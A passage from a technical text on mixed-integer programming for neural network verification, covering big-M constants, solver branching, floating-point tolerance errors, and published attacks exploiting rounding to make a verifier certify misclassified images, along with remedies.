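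Solve time also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same MNIST problems with three solvers. Gurobi took 3.5 seconds on average, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds. Gurobi settled every image, but GLPK timed out on almost 4% of them.

### Built-in maximum and indicator constraints

Some solvers, including Gurobi, let the modeller write $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_k)$ directly. The LP relaxation can't contain such a constraint, so the solver has to translate it. One translation gives each input a variable $s_i \ge 0$ for its distance below the maximum:

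$$y = x_i + s_i, \qquad a_1 + \dots + a_k = 1, \qquad a_i = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ s_i = 0.$$

The implication is an indicator constraint. If the solver replaces it with $s_i \le M_i(1-a_i)$, the result is the usual max-pooling encoding with extra variables for the differences. A built-in maximum therefore saves the modeller some work but does not remove the binary variables.

Using indicator constraints can also produce worse constants. Suppose the modeller writes the example window, without $x_3$, as three indicator constraints. A solver that processes these one at a time uses only the bounds $y \le 5$ and $x_4 \ge 2$, so it computes the looser constant of 3 for $x_4$ instead of 2. If the modeller gives no upper bound on $y$, the solver may find no finite constant at all. Preprocessing may tighten some of these constants, but it is safer to supply bounds on every variable, including the output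 of each window.

Alternatively, the solver can leave the implication out of the relaxation and enforce it only by branching. Until it fixes some selectors, only the bound on $y$ limits $y$ from above. This avoids large constants but gives a weaker relaxation.

### Special ordered sets and branching on a group

A special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1) is a list of variables of which at most one may be nonzero. The pair $s_i$ and $a_i$ forms such a set, which expresses the implication above without a constant. A type 2 set allows two nonzero variables if they are neighbours in the list. Modellers use it for piecewise-linear functions of one variable, where every point lies between two neighbouring breakpoints.

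The selectors of a pooling window can also form an SOS1, which changes how the solver can branch. Ordinary branching fixes one selector to 1 in one branch, which settles the window, and to 0 in the other, which removes one alternative. SOS branching splits the list of selectors into two parts and sets a different part to zero in each branch. With the five alternatives of a merged window, one branch keeps two and the other keeps three.

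| To single out one alternative | Merged window, 5 alternatives | Nine wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Final cases | 5 | 9 |
| Longest path, one selector at a time | 4 branchings | 8 branchings |
| Longest path, halving the list | 3 branchings | 4 branchings |

Halving the list shortens the longest path but leaves the number of final cases unchanged. It works best when neighbours in the list are related, as the pieces of a one-variable function are. The inputs of a pooling window have no natural order, so the modeller must choose one, for example by sorting them by their upper bounds.

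Fixing a selector to 1 also restricts the inputs much more than fixing it to 0. In the example window, the ranges are $[0,4]$ for $x_1$, $[1,3]$ for $x_2$ and $[2,5]$ for $x_4$. If $a_2 = 1$, then $x_2$ is the maximum, so it must be at least 2 and neither of the others can exceed 3. All three ranges shrink, which may make units in earlier layers stable. Setting $a_2 = 0$ shrinks none of them. In a tournament, by contrast, each binary variable chooses between two inequalities, such as $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 \le x_2$, so both branches gain an inequality.

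The choice of selector matters as well. At the sample point ($x_1 = x_2 = 2$, $x_4 = 3.5$) the standard relaxation has $a_1 \approx 0.42$, $a_2 \approx 0.28$ and $a_4 \approx 0.30$. A simple rule is to branch on the variable closest to one half, which is $a_1$. With the inputs held at these values, the results are:

| Selector | Largest $y$ if it is 0 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 4.33 | infeasible |
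| $a_2$ | 4.50 | infeasible |
| $a_4$ | 4.22 | $y = 3.5$, the correct output |

Branching on $a_4$ gives the lowest limit here, so the simple rule picks the wrong variable. Before choosing a variable, solvers often solve the linear programs for a few candidates, which takes time but can avoid this mistake.

### One constant instead of two

In 2019, Tjeng and colleagues published the clearest measurement of how constants affect solver performance. In an ablation test, they removed one improvement at a time from their verifier and ran it on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.1.

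| Verifier | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Total | Mean nodes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every bound, without trying interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One symmetric constant per ReLU | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3.00% |

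(The third row leaves out an initial hour spent on bounds that all the images share.)

In the last row, each ReLU has a single constant $M$, the larger of $-l$ and $u$. For a ReLU with input $v$, the constraints are then $y \le M\delta$ and $y \le v + M(1-\delta)$, and their linear relaxation allows an output of $M/2$ at $v = 0$. This is far too loose when $-l$ and $u$ differ greatly. With $l = -0.1$ and $u = 3$, the symmetric constraints allow 1.5, while the correct constants allow 0.097. The relaxation therefore loosens most for units that were almost stable.

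Computing bounds took 97% of the total time in that row, probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the relaxations of earlier ones. Looser relaxations give looser bounds, which leave more units unstable, so the next layer needs more and harder linear programs. The time for the final MILP rose by an even larger factor, from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

The results above concern ReLU constants in a network without pooling. No comparable measurement for pooling constants seems to have been published as of 2026, but the same arithmetic applies to a pooling window whose maximum is almost decided. Let $x_1$ lie in $[0, 3]$ and $x_2$ in $[2.9, 5]$. The best constants are 5 and 0.1. At the lower bounds, where the maximum is 2.9, they allow $y$ up to 2.94, while using 5 for both inputs allows 3.95. A network with many such windows could be affected in the same way as the network in the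 ablation, because the looser outputs feed into every later bound.

### When zero is not quite zero

Large constants can also make the answer wrong. Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and treat a binary variable as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1, typically 0.00001. If a modeller uses $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ for a ReLU, one constraint is $y \le 1{,}000{,}000\,\delta$. The solver accepts $\delta = 0.00001$ as 0, so the output of a unit that should be off can be as large as 10. With a proven bound of $u = 3$, the same tolerance allows an output of at most 0.00003.

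The constraints for pooling and the output property can be violated in the same way. With a constant of 1,000,000, a value of 0.99999 for the winning input's selector lets the window's output exceed the true maximum by 10, and the same value for a wrong class's selector lets the solver accept that class as a winner when it is 10 behind the correct class.

Such a leak only adds points to those the solver accepts, so on its own it causes false counterexamples but not false proofs. Running the network on these points exposes them as false, but the property remains undecided. For example, if a solver maximizing the lead of a wrong class accepts a false lead of 7, it may discard a subproblem that contains a real counterexample with a lead of 2.

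Rounding can lead to false proofs. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so a computer evaluates $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ as 0. If a network contains weights of very different sizes, rounding in the solver can erase a signal that matters. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited roundoff errors inside the MILP solver to craft networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes.

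### A verifier that certified the wrong images

A verifier can also be wrong about a network that has no unusual weights. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on ordinary networks trained for robustness. They looked for failures on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images that MIPVerify had certified, using three steps.

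First they dimmed each image until the verifier only just certified it, aiming for a point where reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate. They then made the verifier return the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake. Finally they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the permitted region, until the network as it actually runs misclassified the image.

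They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution on processors and graphics cards. All five compute the same function in exact arithmetic, but they round differently. In 82 of the 320 cases, Jia and Rinard found a misclassified image inside a region that MIPVerify had certified:

| Convolution method | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
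| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm uses fewer multiplications but produces larger rounding errors, and it failed most often. In 18 cases the network already misclassified the image the verifier returned, so no random search was necessary.

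The cause was the difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's, so smaller big-M constants would not have prevented these failures. The images were also chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of its error rate on ordinary images. No published failure in this field seems to come from a leaking binary variable specifically. Troxell and colleagues attribute many false counterexamples to numerical tolerances, but the tools that returned them search differently from a plain MILP verifier.

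Looser methods have some protection. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose for inputs so close to the edge. Jia and Rinard could still fool it when they chose the weights themselves, because CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active by multiplying their weight matrices, and the merged network rounds differently from the original. The same caution applies to a MILP built after folding batch normalization or merging stable layers, because the new network equals the original only in real arithmetic.

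### Remedies and their limits

The simplest precautions are to use proven bounds as constants, run the network on every counterexample, and report the result as unknown if the network does not confirm the counterexample. Lowering the tolerance also helps, although it can slow the solver. At a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, a constant of 1,000,000 allows an error of 0.001 instead of 10.

Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, gives no guarantee, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. They also mention that MIPVerify had returned "not a number" for some pruned networks, which no margin would fix.

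An exact MILP solver avoids rounding errors by computing with fractions, but Jia and Rinard see three obstacles to using one. It would probably be too slow for the amount of arithmetic in a network. The bounds that go into the program would also have to be exact. The proof would hold only for a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, which no common deep-learning library offers.

A conservative solver is more practical. It still uses floating-point numbers but rounds every result in the safe direction. This works because a proof by adding inequalities survives small errors in the multipliers. The network $y = -p - q$ from the first section had such a proof: adding four inequalities with a weight of 1 each gave $2p + 2q \le 8$, and hence $y \ge -4$. Suppose the solver returns 0.999 instead of 1 for the second inequality, $p \le s + 4(1-\delta_p)$. The terms no longer cancel, and the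 sum is

$$1.999p + 2q \ \le\ 7.996 + 0.004\,\delta_p - 0.001\,s.$$

Since $\delta_p \le 1$, $s \ge -4$ and $p \le 4$, this gives $2p + 2q \le 8.008$, so $y \ge -4.004$ and the property $y > -5$ still follows. Each leftover term is a small coefficient times a variable with known bounds, so tight bounds keep the loss small here too.

Such a proof covers the deployed network only if the constraints also allow for rounding in the network's own layers. Changing how the network runs, for example by switching to the Winograd algorithm or to lower-precision hardware, can invalidate that allowance, so Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state the implementations for which their results hold.

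Quantization removes the mismatch. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, then every weighted sum is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$, provided the bias is too. As long as the rounding error stays below half of that step, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. With $s_0 = s_1 = \tfrac{1}{16}$, the step is about 0.004, so rounding corrects errors of up to 0.0019. The verifier and the network then compute the same function on any hardware that meets this limit. Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantization. The verifier still needs a sound solver, however, and the rounded activations are step functions, whose jumps make the relaxations looser.
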